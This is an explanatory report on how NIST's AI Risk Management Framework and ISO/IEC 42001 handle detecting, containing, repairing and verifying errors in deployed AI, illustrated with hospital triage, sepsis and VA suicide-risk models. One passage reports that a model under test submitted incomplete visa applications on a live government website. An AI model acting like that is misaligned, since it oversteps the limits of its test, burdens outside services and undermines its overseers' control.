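# How AI risk management and assurance frameworks handle error correction and post-deployment monitoring

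## What it means to correct an AI system after release

AI systems continue to make errors after people start to rely on them. Correcting those errors is partly technical and partly organisational, and both risk management frameworks and laws now cover it. A risk management framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should identify, measure, treat and track its risks. The best-known ones for AI come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The European Union, some US states and the regulators of medical devices, vehicles and banks have also written rules. Most of these texts call for post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, defines this broadly as any type of measurement of a system that is at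 least partly in working use. The texts differ much more on what should happen when monitoring reveals an error.

### One error, six steps

A hospital emergency department might use a model to predict, from what the nurse records at triage, which arriving patients will need a bed. Suppose the model begins to underestimate that need in patients over 65. *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* reports a similar weakness, with noticeably worse calibration for patients aged 65 and older, meaning that predicted risks matched actual admission rates less closely for them. This is probably because older patients often have several illnesses at once, which standard triage variables do not fully capture. To correct the error in the hospital's model, people have to detect it, report it, contain the harm, diagnose the cause, repair the system and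 verify that the repair worked.

Errors can be hard to detect after release. Overall accuracy can hold steady while results for one age group get worse, so someone has to check groups such as the over-65s separately. Rao and colleagues note that true outcomes often arrive late, cost money to collect or never arrive. The model's output can also hide its mistakes. If an 80-year-old gets a low score and the doctor sends her home partly because of it, the record will seem to confirm that she didn't need a bed, even if she did.

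When an alert leads doctors to treat a patient in time, she does not get worse, and the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) addresses this problem. Monitoring only untreated patients avoids the distortion, but most of them have low risk scores, so this method can signal deterioration in a model that has not deteriorated. The paper offers a statistical procedure that avoids this error under certain assumptions about which patients receive treatment, and it uses simulations to examine how too much trust in a model may delay detection. The evaluation of predictive models after deployment had still received little attention by June 2026, according to Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*.

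Whoever notices the error has to tell someone who can act on it. Frameworks usually use the term "incident" for an event in which the system caused harm or broke a rule, and sometimes "near miss" for one that could have become an incident but did not. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and some did not know where to send a report about a model's behaviour. The reports that are filed may not help much. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the US Food and Drug Administration's adverse-event reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. Much of the data was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing on how well a model's training data represented its patients, which a hospital would want to know if its model had a problem with patients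 over 65.

Sometimes outsiders both detect and report errors. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a model called REACH VET, which each month flags the 0.1% of its patients with the highest predicted risk of suicide. In March 2024 the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans warned that the model did not account for military sexual trauma. One in three women and one in 50 men had told a VA clinician of such trauma, according to Government Executive (2024). That May, The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm to Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reported that VA officials had considered the variable, along with hundreds of others, and left it out. The VA launched a new version in 2025 that includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence among its risk factors, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

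Until a repair is ready, the hospital has to limit the harm. It could have a senior nurse review every patient over 65, or it could switch the model off. The University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, after nurses said there were too many. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, so it could not show whether the extra alerts were wrong. People often have to contain a problem before they know its cause, and pausing a model also stops its correct alerts. *High Time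 for Pathology AI* therefore recommends that pathology departments define stop thresholds and have a plan for undoing every update.

The right repair depends on what caused the error. A triage model may make errors because its form leaves out chronic illnesses, because a care home has opened nearby and changed who comes in, or because the hospital's software has started to send ages in a new format. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, includes finding the precise cause before refining the model. A plausible diagnosis can still be wrong. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, 2025) covers veterans involved with the criminal legal system, who have among the highest suicide rates of all VA patients. Clinicians had suggested that the model lacked predictors such as severe pain and family discord, but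 adding these did not improve its predictions.

They also tried a more general repair, retraining the model only on legally involved veterans. A model trained on all VA patients missed 55.1% of the veterans in this group who attempted or died by suicide within 30 days. The retrained model missed 52.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With the clinicians' extra predictors, the figure was 53.6%. All these figures come from the data used to train the models, so the results for new patients would probably be worse.

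Verifying a fix means testing that the error is gone, stays gone and has not been replaced by a new one. *PRIME 2.0* proposes that teams repeat every test they ran before the first deployment. Outside verification of the sepsis model's fix took years. Epic Systems released the model in 2018, several outside studies found that it performed poorly, and Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022. The first large outside check of the rebuilt version across several health systems appeared in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters, and the new one did better at all four health systems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of septic from other patients, the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and the new one between 0.82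 and 0.92. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group clearly worse off.

Even after the repair, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The new version also cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, which left about 30% of septic patients at Michigan with no reliable score before sepsis set in. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

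### Correction and corrective action

Quality managers distinguish correction from corrective action, though everyday speech does not. In ISO 9000:2015, ISO's vocabulary for quality management, a correction eliminates a detected nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), while corrective action eliminates its cause so that the failure does not happen again. The American National Standards Institute explains the first term in *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action* and gives the wording for the second in *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action*.

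In the emergency department, calling the 80-year-old back in and raising her score by hand are both corrections. Adding chronic illnesses to the triage form would be corrective action, as would a rule that nobody accepts a model update without seeing its results by age group. ANSI's examples of corrective action include extra training, new equipment and new processes, most of which change the organisation more than the product. An organisation can log many corrections over several years without taking any corrective action.

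REACH VET falls somewhere in between. The VA removed one cause of error when it added the missing risk factors. But one of those factors was missing because officials had decided to leave it out, and a new version of the model does not by itself change how officials make such decisions.

### Why a learned model is hard to patch

When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually reproduce the fault, find the lines of code responsible and change them. A learned model has no line of code that makes it underrate patients over 65. The behaviour comes from numerical parameters that training fitted to past cases, often from many of them jointly. Correction is harder in large models, but small ones have the problem too. REACH VET was a logistic regression with only about 60 predictors, and its performance for legally involved veterans still barely changed.

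Generative systems can also produce different results for the same request, so one clean rerun is weak evidence that a fault is gone. If an error occurs independently in 1% of runs, a tester who repeats the request 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The tester would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The triage model doesn't have this problem if it always gives the same score for the same inputs, but a chatbot that took the patient's history would.

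Retraining a model to correct a fault can also change behaviour that nobody meant to touch, because it refits the model's parameters. In an experiment in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), researchers repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a growing dataset that included the model's own labels. Over 90 rounds, the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. Average accuracy rose by 2.4% when the model had labelled half of the samples, and by 1.6% when it had labelled 80%, but its tendency to over-predict dogs kept growing. A team that watched only average accuracy would have missed this. The emergency department runs a similar risk if it retrains on past admissions, because the model's low scores helped to decide who was admitted.

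### What each repair leaves in place

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as responses to a decline in performance. Teams can also go back to an earlier version, and with language models they often add a filter or change the instructions.

| Repair | What the team does | What it leaves untouched |
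|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into use | The earlier version's own errors, and any change in the patients or the setting since then |
| Filter | Adds a separate check that blocks certain inputs or outputs | The model's tendency to produce the fault, and every case that the filter fails to recognise |
| Changed instructions | Rewrites the standing text that a language model receives with each request | The learned parameters, so the fault may return under other wording |
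| Recalibration | Adjusts the scores, for example for one age group | The order in which the model ranks patients within that group |
| Retraining | Fits the parameters again on new or reweighted data | Anything that the data do not record |
| Restricted use | Stops using the system for some people or tasks | The model itself, and its errors in the uses that remain |
| Withdrawal | Stops using the system altogether | Harm already done, and the need that the system served |

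The triage study proposes age-specific recalibration by Platt scaling, which passes each score through a fitted S-shaped curve. This can raise scores that are too low throughout an age group, but it cannot help a model distinguish sicker 80-year-olds from healthier ones, because the curve keeps them in the same order. Retraining on richer data might help with that. Either repair may stop working over time, however, and the data used for retraining are seldom fully current. The VA's updated model went into use in 2025 but was trained on data from veterans observed between 2016 and 2019, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*.

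### Risk management and assurance

The hospital and its vendor are responsible for all of this work. Risk management defines who checks the results by age group, how often, and who may switch the model off. Assurance is meant to give patients and regulators a reason to believe that the work succeeded, which those instructions alone don't provide.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), part 1 of standard 15026, treats assurance as whatever justifies confidence that a claim about a system holds or will hold. Under this standard, an assurance case is a reasoned argument that others can audit. It states the claim, the evidence and the assumptions, and explains how the evidence and assumptions support the claim and why this type of reasoning suits the claim. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which replaced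 the 2019 edition in December 2025, still builds on claims, argument and evidence.

For the emergency department, the claim might be that over the next year the model will underrate patients over 65 no more often than younger ones. The evidence would be test results by age group, and one assumption would be that the mix of patients stays stable. The hospital can also use the same monthly figures for its own risk management, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* describes assurance as a component of wider risk management. The fit with AI is imperfect because the 2019 edition of the ISO standard excludes assurance for a service that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, and many AI systems fit that description after release.

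Framework writers have to decide how far to specify the repair. A rule requiring retraining would have done very little for legally involved veterans, while a rule asking only for suitable action lets a hospital keep using the old sepsis model. They also have to decide whether a record of errors found and repaired should itself count as assurance. Outside researchers have confirmed that Epic's second version is measurably better than its first, but hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, which several outside studies found inadequate. The University of Michigan paused the first version's alerts in 2020 but was using it again when the second arrived there in November 2024.

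## NIST: name the outcome and leave the method to the organisation

NIST leaves organisations to decide how to fix problems with their AI systems. The agency publishes measurements, standards and guidance, but it cannot fine organisations for ignoring them. Its main text on AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it wrote under a 2020 law. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure and manage.

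NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory briefly states an outcome. The outcome for MEASURE 2.4, for instance, is that somebody monitors the system's behaviour in production. The organisation decides who does the monitoring, how often and with which metric. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations may apply only a selection of the subcategories.

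### What the framework covers after release

Ten subcategories bear directly on correction. The table sets them against the six steps.

| Subcategory | What the organisation should have | Steps it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 4.3 | Practices that make it possible to test, spot incidents and share information | Detect, report |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of the system and its components in production | Detect |
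| MEASURE 3.1 | People, methods and records for tracking known, unexpected and emerging risks | Detect |
| MEASURE 3.2 | Some consideration of how to track risks that are hard to measure | Detect |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against results | Detect, report |
| MANAGE 2.3 | Procedures for responding to a risk that nobody had foreseen, and recovering from it | Contain, partly repair |
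| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for overriding or switching off a system that departs from its intended use | Contain |
| MANAGE 4.1 | A monitoring plan that includes user feedback, appeals, incident response, recovery and change management | Detect, report, contain, partly repair |
| MANAGE 4.2 | Measurable improvement work as part of system updates | Repair |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Communication about incidents and errors, and documented processes for tracking them and recovering | Report, partly repair |

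Detection is covered most, by six of the ten outcomes. MEASURE 3.3 describes the kind of channel that Disabled American Veterans could have used to warn about REACH VET. Containment is also fairly well covered. When the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in 2020, it did roughly what MANAGE 2.4 describes.

The framework is vaguer about repair. Several subcategories refer to "recovery", which in cybersecurity usually means restoring service after an attack. A hospital could recover in that sense by pausing its triage model, letting nurses decide for a month, and then switching the same model back on without repairing anything. Michigan also went back to its old sepsis model after pausing it.

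None of the ten mentions finding the cause of an error or testing a repair. The closest equivalents to a test are elsewhere in the measure function. Under MEASURE 1.2, organisations regularly assess whether their existing controls work. Under MEASURE 2.5, they demonstrate that a system they are about to deploy is valid and reliable. A retrained triage model counts as such a system, so a careful hospital would test it again, but a less careful one could cite overall accuracy without checking patients over 65 separately. MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, might not help either, because it refers to the concerns that the hospital identified when it mapped the system. If age was not among them, the hospital does not have to check it after retraining.

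### What the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile add

The framework's online companion, the Playbook, explains each subcategory and suggests actions. It is also voluntary, but much more concrete. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page for the fourth function, includes the two steps that the ten subcategories leave out. After an organisation has bypassed or deactivated a system, NIST suggests that it analyse the root cause and set criteria for redeploying updated components. NIST also suggests retiring components that cannot meet the criteria.

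The hospital might decide, for example, to switch its triage model back on only when predicted and actual admission rates for patients over 65 differ by less than two percentage points on the past month's arrivals. This would be a real test of the repair, and the hospital would have committed to it in advance. But NIST doesn't suggest a number or say that the criteria should concern the error that led to the shutdown, so a hospital could choose to allow a ten-point difference or to test overall accuracy instead.

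These suggestions also apply only after somebody has switched the system off, but teams often repair a model while it stays in use. For such cases the page says more generally, under MANAGE 4.2, that regular monitoring makes it easier to analyse root causes. It adds that an improvement may be a change to the organisation's procedures, without any change to the model. This is close to what quality managers call corrective action, although the page uses that term only in a question about data quality.

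Under MANAGE 4.3, NIST suggests keeping two databases. One holds reported errors, near misses and incidents, with the date, the number of reports, the severity and the response. The other holds changes to the system, with the reason for each change and how the team made, tested and deployed it. An auditor with access to both could start from a nurse's complaint, find the change that followed and see how the team tested it.

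When a hospital buys a model, however, that trail may be split between two organisations, with the complaint held by the hospital and the change log by the vendor. The Playbook partly addresses this by suggesting that organisations monitor third-party systems and set up ways for suppliers and users to report problems. It also warns that poor documentation of pre-trained models hinders root cause analysis, and suggests sharing errors and near misses with other organisations that run similar systems. For example, one hospital's findings about the first Epic sepsis model could have been useful to many others.

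NIST also recommends recording whether each error "has been repaired" and how the repair can reach everyone affected. The organisation judges this itself, and the Playbook does not define what counts as repaired. The suggested actions for MEASURE 3.1, which the online catalogue myctrl.tools reproduces, include measuring how long the organisation takes to respond to errors and tracking the quality of the responses. Response time is easy to measure, but a hospital could answer every complaint within a day and repair nothing. Response quality matters more here, but the Playbook does not define it, so the organisation has to.

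In July 2024 NIST published the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. According to myctrl.tools, the Profile suggests conducting after-action assessments that verify incident response and recovery. It also suggests publishing reports on a system's performance and the feedback it has received. It recommends post-mortem analyses to find root causes and prevent repeats, and doesn't limit them to systems that have been switched off.

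NIST's text includes verification in the form of after-action assessments, but these check how well the organisation responded. Suppose the hospital uses a chatbot to take patients' histories, and it sometimes leaves out a drug allergy. The staff might notice quickly, withdraw the chatbot, tell the affected patients and bring it back with new instructions. An assessment could fairly conclude that the response had gone well, but only many repeated runs would show whether the chatbot still occasionally leaves out an allergy.

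### The revision

All of this guidance is due to change. According to a notice on the web version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), a revised framework is in progress. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. By early December 2026 NIST had not published a revised text. NIST originally planned to update the Playbook frequently, but now plans to update it after the framework is finished.

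The deletions in the Action Plan don't target any of the ten subcategories on correction. They are more likely to affect GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity. The revision could still change the rest, but for now organisations are working with the January 2023 wording.

Since autumn 2026, US federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, for what earlier ones call AI. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the end of September 2026 but still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

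### Why leave the method open?

The most obvious reason to leave the method to the organisation is that the right repair varies widely. Recalibration suits some errors in a triage model and retraining suits others, and a chatbot needs a different kind of test. If NIST had written one procedure for all of these cases, it would have been wrong for most of them.

The acceptable amount of error also depends on where a model is used. A recommendation model that is often wrong can be acceptable in a shop but not in an emergency department. NIST therefore doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance and tells organisations to follow their sector's rules where these exist. On this view, the framework covers what sector rules leave out, and medical regulators are better placed than NIST to say how a medical model should be repaired.

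Rao and colleagues found support for this position among practitioners. They list the dependence of monitoring on the particular use as a separate barrier. One workshop participant complained that every use case had its own logic for generating metrics, which made it hard to build shared monitoring tools. The complaint was about a lack of standardisation, but the same variation between use cases would make a standard difficult to write.

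Methods also go out of date quickly. NIST published the framework about two months after the release of ChatGPT. A detailed procedure from that time would probably have assumed a model with fixed outputs and a labelled test set, and would be a poor guide to AI agents that carry out long tasks and rarely do them the same way twice. MEASURE 2.4 applies to those agents as written. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that there was no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and the question was still unsettled by the time of the workshops. Rao and colleagues quote a warning by Manheim and co-authors that standards written today are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year".

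Organisations also differ in size. The external validation of Epic's rebuilt sepsis model used 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. A rural hospital with one data analyst could not do that, and would probably ignore a voluntary framework that demanded it. The Playbook says on its governance page that policies "will vary based on available resources and risk profiles". Workshop participants mentioned the cost of monitoring several times, and also the difficulty of hiring people who can do it. Some organisations may avoid monitoring altogether because it costs too much.

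Prescribing a test also encourages people to focus on passing it. NIST warned in 2023 that organisations can game measurements or oversimplify them, and workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are rewarded for meeting it. If every hospital had to report calibration for patients over 65, vendors would soon improve it for that group, but they might not improve it for patients with rare diseases.

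### When the outcome is a procedure

These arguments don't settle the matter, because most of the subcategories don't name the outcomes that patients care about. Suppose the hospital does everything in the table. It has a monitoring plan, a complaints form, an incident log and a named doctor who can switch the model off. It discusses updates with a patients' group. When the over-65 problem appears, it tells the staff, asks the vendor for a retrained model and installs it. But nobody then compares predicted and actual admissions for patients over 65. The hospital can reasonably claim to have met all ten subcategories, but it doesn't know whether the error is gone.

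In NIST's subcategories on correction, procedures "are followed", mechanisms and practices "are in place", and plans "are implemented". These outcomes concern the organisation's paperwork and habits, so it could achieve all of them while the error itself persists. Under MEASURE 2.6, the outcome concerns the system itself. The organisation demonstrates that a system to be deployed is safe and that its remaining risk stays within the risk tolerance, but the method is still left open.

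The framework also lets an organisation decide not to repair an error. Under MANAGE 1.3, it can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a serious risk. It sets its own risk tolerance where no outside rule does, and under MANAGE 1.4 it documents the risks that remain. NIST is right that trying to eliminate every risk can waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. A hospital, for example, might sensibly spend money on nurses before a slightly better model. But a patient may be unable to tell whether an error was repaired or accepted. The Playbook suggests telling "relevant downstream AI actors" about remaining risks, which would cover a hospital that buys a model more clearly than the patients the model scores.

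A defender of the framework could reply that this criticism asks too much. NIST wrote the framework to help organisations that want to manage their risks, and an organisation that only wants to look compliant can get around almost any text. NIST also does not certify anyone against the framework. Organisations that want a certificate can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, and NIST offers a table that matches the framework's subcategories to that standard's controls.

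This is a fair defence of the framework as risk management, but a weaker one if someone offers compliance with the framework as assurance. NIST itself hopes that managing risks will "cultivate public trust". Patients asked to trust the triage model need some evidence about the model, and a document showing that the hospital has a procedure for errors doesn't provide it.

The case for flexibility is a case against prescribing methods, so it doesn't explain the gap. NIST could add an outcome such as "after a repair, the organisation shows that the error is gone and that no new one has replaced it". This would apply to both a logistic regression and a chatbot, and it would stay current as testing methods improved. A small hospital could begin checking a repair with a spreadsheet of last month's patients over 65. If it had too few patients to reach a firm conclusion, or if the patients' true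 outcomes arrived late, it could say so, as organisations already do under MEASURE 1.1 when they document risks they cannot measure.

Such an outcome would make some organisations slower to install useful updates, and some would present a weak test as proof. But they would at least have to produce the test, so other people could see how weak it was.

### What practitioners told NIST

How much the gap matters depends on how organisations use their freedom. The best evidence from NIST is AI 800-4, published by Rao and colleagues in March 2026. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium, including model developers, companies that deploy AI, third-party evaluators and academics. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments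 by theme.

They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operational: does the service run consistently across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: how do people interact with the system, and is it transparent to them?
- Security: is it open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and policies?
- Large-scale impacts: what wider effects does it have on people?

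The over-65 error would come under functionality. Participants said that teams monitoring functionality needed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or corrective action. Participants were more worried about how to monitor it than about what to monitor, and the reverse was true for compliance.

All six categories concern measurement, but participants also reported a lack of guidance on how to respond to incidents and flaws. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who is responsible for remedying incidents, who can act on a finding, and whether there is a way to backtrack after a harm.

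The framework was more than two years old by then, and the Generative AI Profile had been out for most of a year. Both contain suggestions on these points. In the Playbook, MANAGE 2.3 includes response plans, and MANAGE 2.4 includes thresholds for switching a system off. The participants may not have read these suggestions, or they may have found that advice to establish a response plan doesn't help much when you don't know what to put in it. The published comments don't show which, but I'd guess both problems are common.

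NIST did not record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes, and nobody counted how many participants lacked a plan. The two workshops were small and invitation-only. The comments show that well-informed people had this problem in 2025, but not how widespread it was.

The framework is one reason it can be unclear who should repair an error. In 2023 NIST wrote that everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system. When a hospital buys a triage model, it can detect an error but can't retrain the model, while the vendor can retrain it but may never see the hospital's patients. Each could wait for the other to act, even if both have sound procedures.

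Some participants also doubted that an organisation's monitoring of itself could reassure anyone else. One asked how people could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Another pointed out that third-party evaluations are often one-off, which makes them a poor way to find out whether a repair has lasted. Rao and colleagues set out to document such problems and leave solutions to later work.

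### From monitoring to incident response

NIST took up incident response at a workshop on 14 May 2026. The AI Action Plan had made NIST responsible for helping to bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. In their workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident and planned separate guidance for each. The categories are attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data, and harm caused by the use or malfunction of an AI system.

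The triage error belongs in the second category, which includes operational failures in high-stakes settings. It might still fall outside the guidance, because the planned work on misuse and malfunction focuses on national security and public safety. A model that slightly underrates older patients in one hospital causes harm slowly, without an obvious emergency.

Raunak and Cihon also asked whether AI incidents differ from those covered by SP 800-61, the cybersecurity guidance that NIST (2025) revised in April. After a cyberattack, a team can often restore a clean copy of the system from before the intrusion. That correction isn't available for a triage model that has underrated older patients since its first day, because no clean copy exists.

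More than 400 people attended the workshop, and NIST published the findings as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, the next steps include updating SP 800-61 and exploring new resources for model developers. NIST also plans work on collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users. Practitioners had raised much the same question about roles a year earlier.

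Federal agencies have less freedom than hospitals and companies because they must follow memo M-25-21 (2025) from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Rao and colleagues cite the memo for its requirements on continuous monitoring. It sets minimum practices for uses of AI that it classes as high-impact, and agencies must stop any such use that doesn't comply. The VA is one of the agencies it covers.

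Pressure on the companies that build the most capable models has so far come mainly through public demands and voluntary guidance. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, and within days three federal agencies published advice on handling incidents.

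*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. They include notifying affected parties and the government, and verifying containment before an agent resumes its activity. A developer could pass that check with an agent that would cause the same incident again if the containment failed.

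## ISO/IEC 42001: a certified procedure for corrective action

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is the certifiable counterpart to NIST's framework. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it word for word as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Certified organisations must look for the cause of a failure and review whether their remedy worked, two steps that NIST's subcategories on correction leave out.

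### What a certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs some part of its work. Other management system standards cover quality (ISO 9001), information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and medical devices (ISO 13485). Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 apply to every organisation that seeks a certificate, whether it builds AI systems or only uses them. Annex A adds 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies each omission in writing.

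A certification body audits the organisation, and a national accreditation body checks the certification body. Certificates typically last three years, with surveillance audits every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The general rules for certifiers are in ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), whose introduction describes certification as "one means of providing assurance". A certificate should show that the management system meets the standard, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's own policy and objectives, and that the organisation uses it in practice. Because the certificate covers a management system, the hospital could hold one for its own system but not for its triage model.

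### Clause 10, step by step

Clause 10.2 sets out what an organisation must do when a nonconformity occurs.

| What the organisation must do | Step of correction | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control and correct the nonconformity, where applicable | Contain, repair | How quickly |
| Deal with the consequences | Contain, repair | Whom to tell, and what to do for them |
| Review the nonconformity and determine its causes | Diagnose | The method, and how deep to dig |
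| Find out whether similar cases exist or could occur | Detect | How widely to search |
| Carry out any action needed | Repair | Whether any action is needed |
| Review whether the corrective action was effective | Verify | The test, the pass mark and the waiting time |
| Change the management system if necessary | Repair | When a change is necessary |
| Keep records of the nonconformity, the actions and the results | Supports all six | Who outside may see them |

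The clause covers both correction and corrective action. The search for similar cases is also valuable, because a triage form that causes errors in one model may cause them in others.

The organisation has to determine the cause, but it may then decide that the effects don't justify removing it, since corrective actions need only be "appropriate to the effects" of the nonconformity. The organisation has to review the effectiveness of corrective actions only, so if the hospital raises one patient's score by hand and decides to do nothing more, clause 10.2 doesn't require it to check anything afterwards.

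### How errors come to light

Clause 9 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when, to keep the results, and to run internal audits with impartial auditors. Top management must review the whole system at planned intervals, and the review must cover trends in nonconformities and corrective actions. The hospital's directors should therefore learn of a fault that returned three times in a year.

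The controls in Annex A come closer to the AI system itself:

- A.6.2.6 covers ongoing operation, which should include at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- A.6.2.8 calls for event logs, at the minimum while the system is in use.
- A.8.3 gives interested parties a way to report adverse impacts. This would cover a group such as Disabled American Veterans.
- A.8.4 calls for a plan to communicate incidents to users. Incident data are the subject of a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25870.

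The users of a triage model are nurses and doctors, so a hospital could satisfy A.8.4 by telling them about an incident without telling the patients. The accompanying guidance does recommend that the hospital check whether it has a duty to notify anyone else.

That guidance also addresses a problem that NIST's framework left unsettled, which is that a hospital may see an error but need the vendor to repair it. If a purchased system does not perform as intended, the buyer should require the supplier to take corrective action. But this is only a recommendation, and a small hospital may have little power over a large vendor.

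### When a wrong answer is a nonconformity

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set an accuracy level for any model. A wrong prediction therefore counts as a nonconformity and triggers clause 10.2 only if it breaks a requirement set elsewhere, usually by the organisation itself.

The guidance suggests one possible requirement, a minimum F1 score. This is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. It equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same figure plus the missed cases and the false alarms. Suppose the hospital requires 0.70, and that 1,000 patients arrive in a month with these results:

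| Patients | Needed a bed | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 140 | 119 | 21 | 35 | 0.81 |
| 65 and over | 150 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 0.64 |
| All | 290 | 199 | 91 | 55 | 0.73 |

If the requirement applies to all patients together, the model passes with 0.73, so there is no nonconformity, although the model misses almost half of the older patients who need a bed. Clause 10.2 therefore does not require the hospital to find the cause or fix anything, and the hospital can keep its certificate.

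If the requirement applies to each age group, 0.64 is a nonconformity and the whole procedure starts. A senior nurse reviews every older patient, and the hospital calls back people it sent home. Its analysts trace the problem to the triage form and check the other models that use it. The vendor adds the chronic illnesses that the form left out and retrains the model, and the hospital remeasures the score and files the results. One good month would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because with 150 older patients needing a bed, chance alone can move the share the model catches by about eight percentage points either way.

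Other parts of the standard make the first outcome less likely. A requirement can be "generally implied or obligatory" as well as stated, and a hospital would struggle to argue that its model wasn't expected to work for older people. The organisation must also assess the system's potential consequences for individuals and groups, and a competent assessment would probably mention age. Under clause 8.3, it must verify that its treatment of known risks works and revise it if not. If the hospital had listed poor results for older patients as a risk, it would have to track that risk even without an F1 requirement.

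An unwritten expectation is harder to audit, however, because auditors have to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement. The hospital could also weaken the requirement, since the guidance lists performance requirements among the things to reconsider when a system can't meet its evaluation criteria. If the hospital lowered its threshold to 0.60, it would no longer have a nonconformity. For the same reason, a strict hospital may log more nonconformities than a lax one with an identical model, so the raw count is a poor way to compare them.

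### How auditors close a nonconformity

Certification auditors also look for nonconformities in the management system itself. They might find that the hospital never reviewed whether its corrective actions worked. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, as quoted in European Accreditation's *Definition of nonconformity*, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's capability to achieve its intended results and minor otherwise. Several minor nonconformities on the same issue can add up to a major one.

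*Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), a Philippine form for checking certification bodies, sets out the procedure as a series of questions. The client analyses the cause of a nonconformity and describes its correction and corrective action. The auditor may not suggest the cause or the solution. The certifier then verifies that the action was effective, often from documents alone. For a major nonconformity, it must do this before granting a certificate, and if it can't do so within six months of the main audit, it must repeat that audit. For a minor one, it only needs to accept the client's plan, and it checks the result at a later audit.

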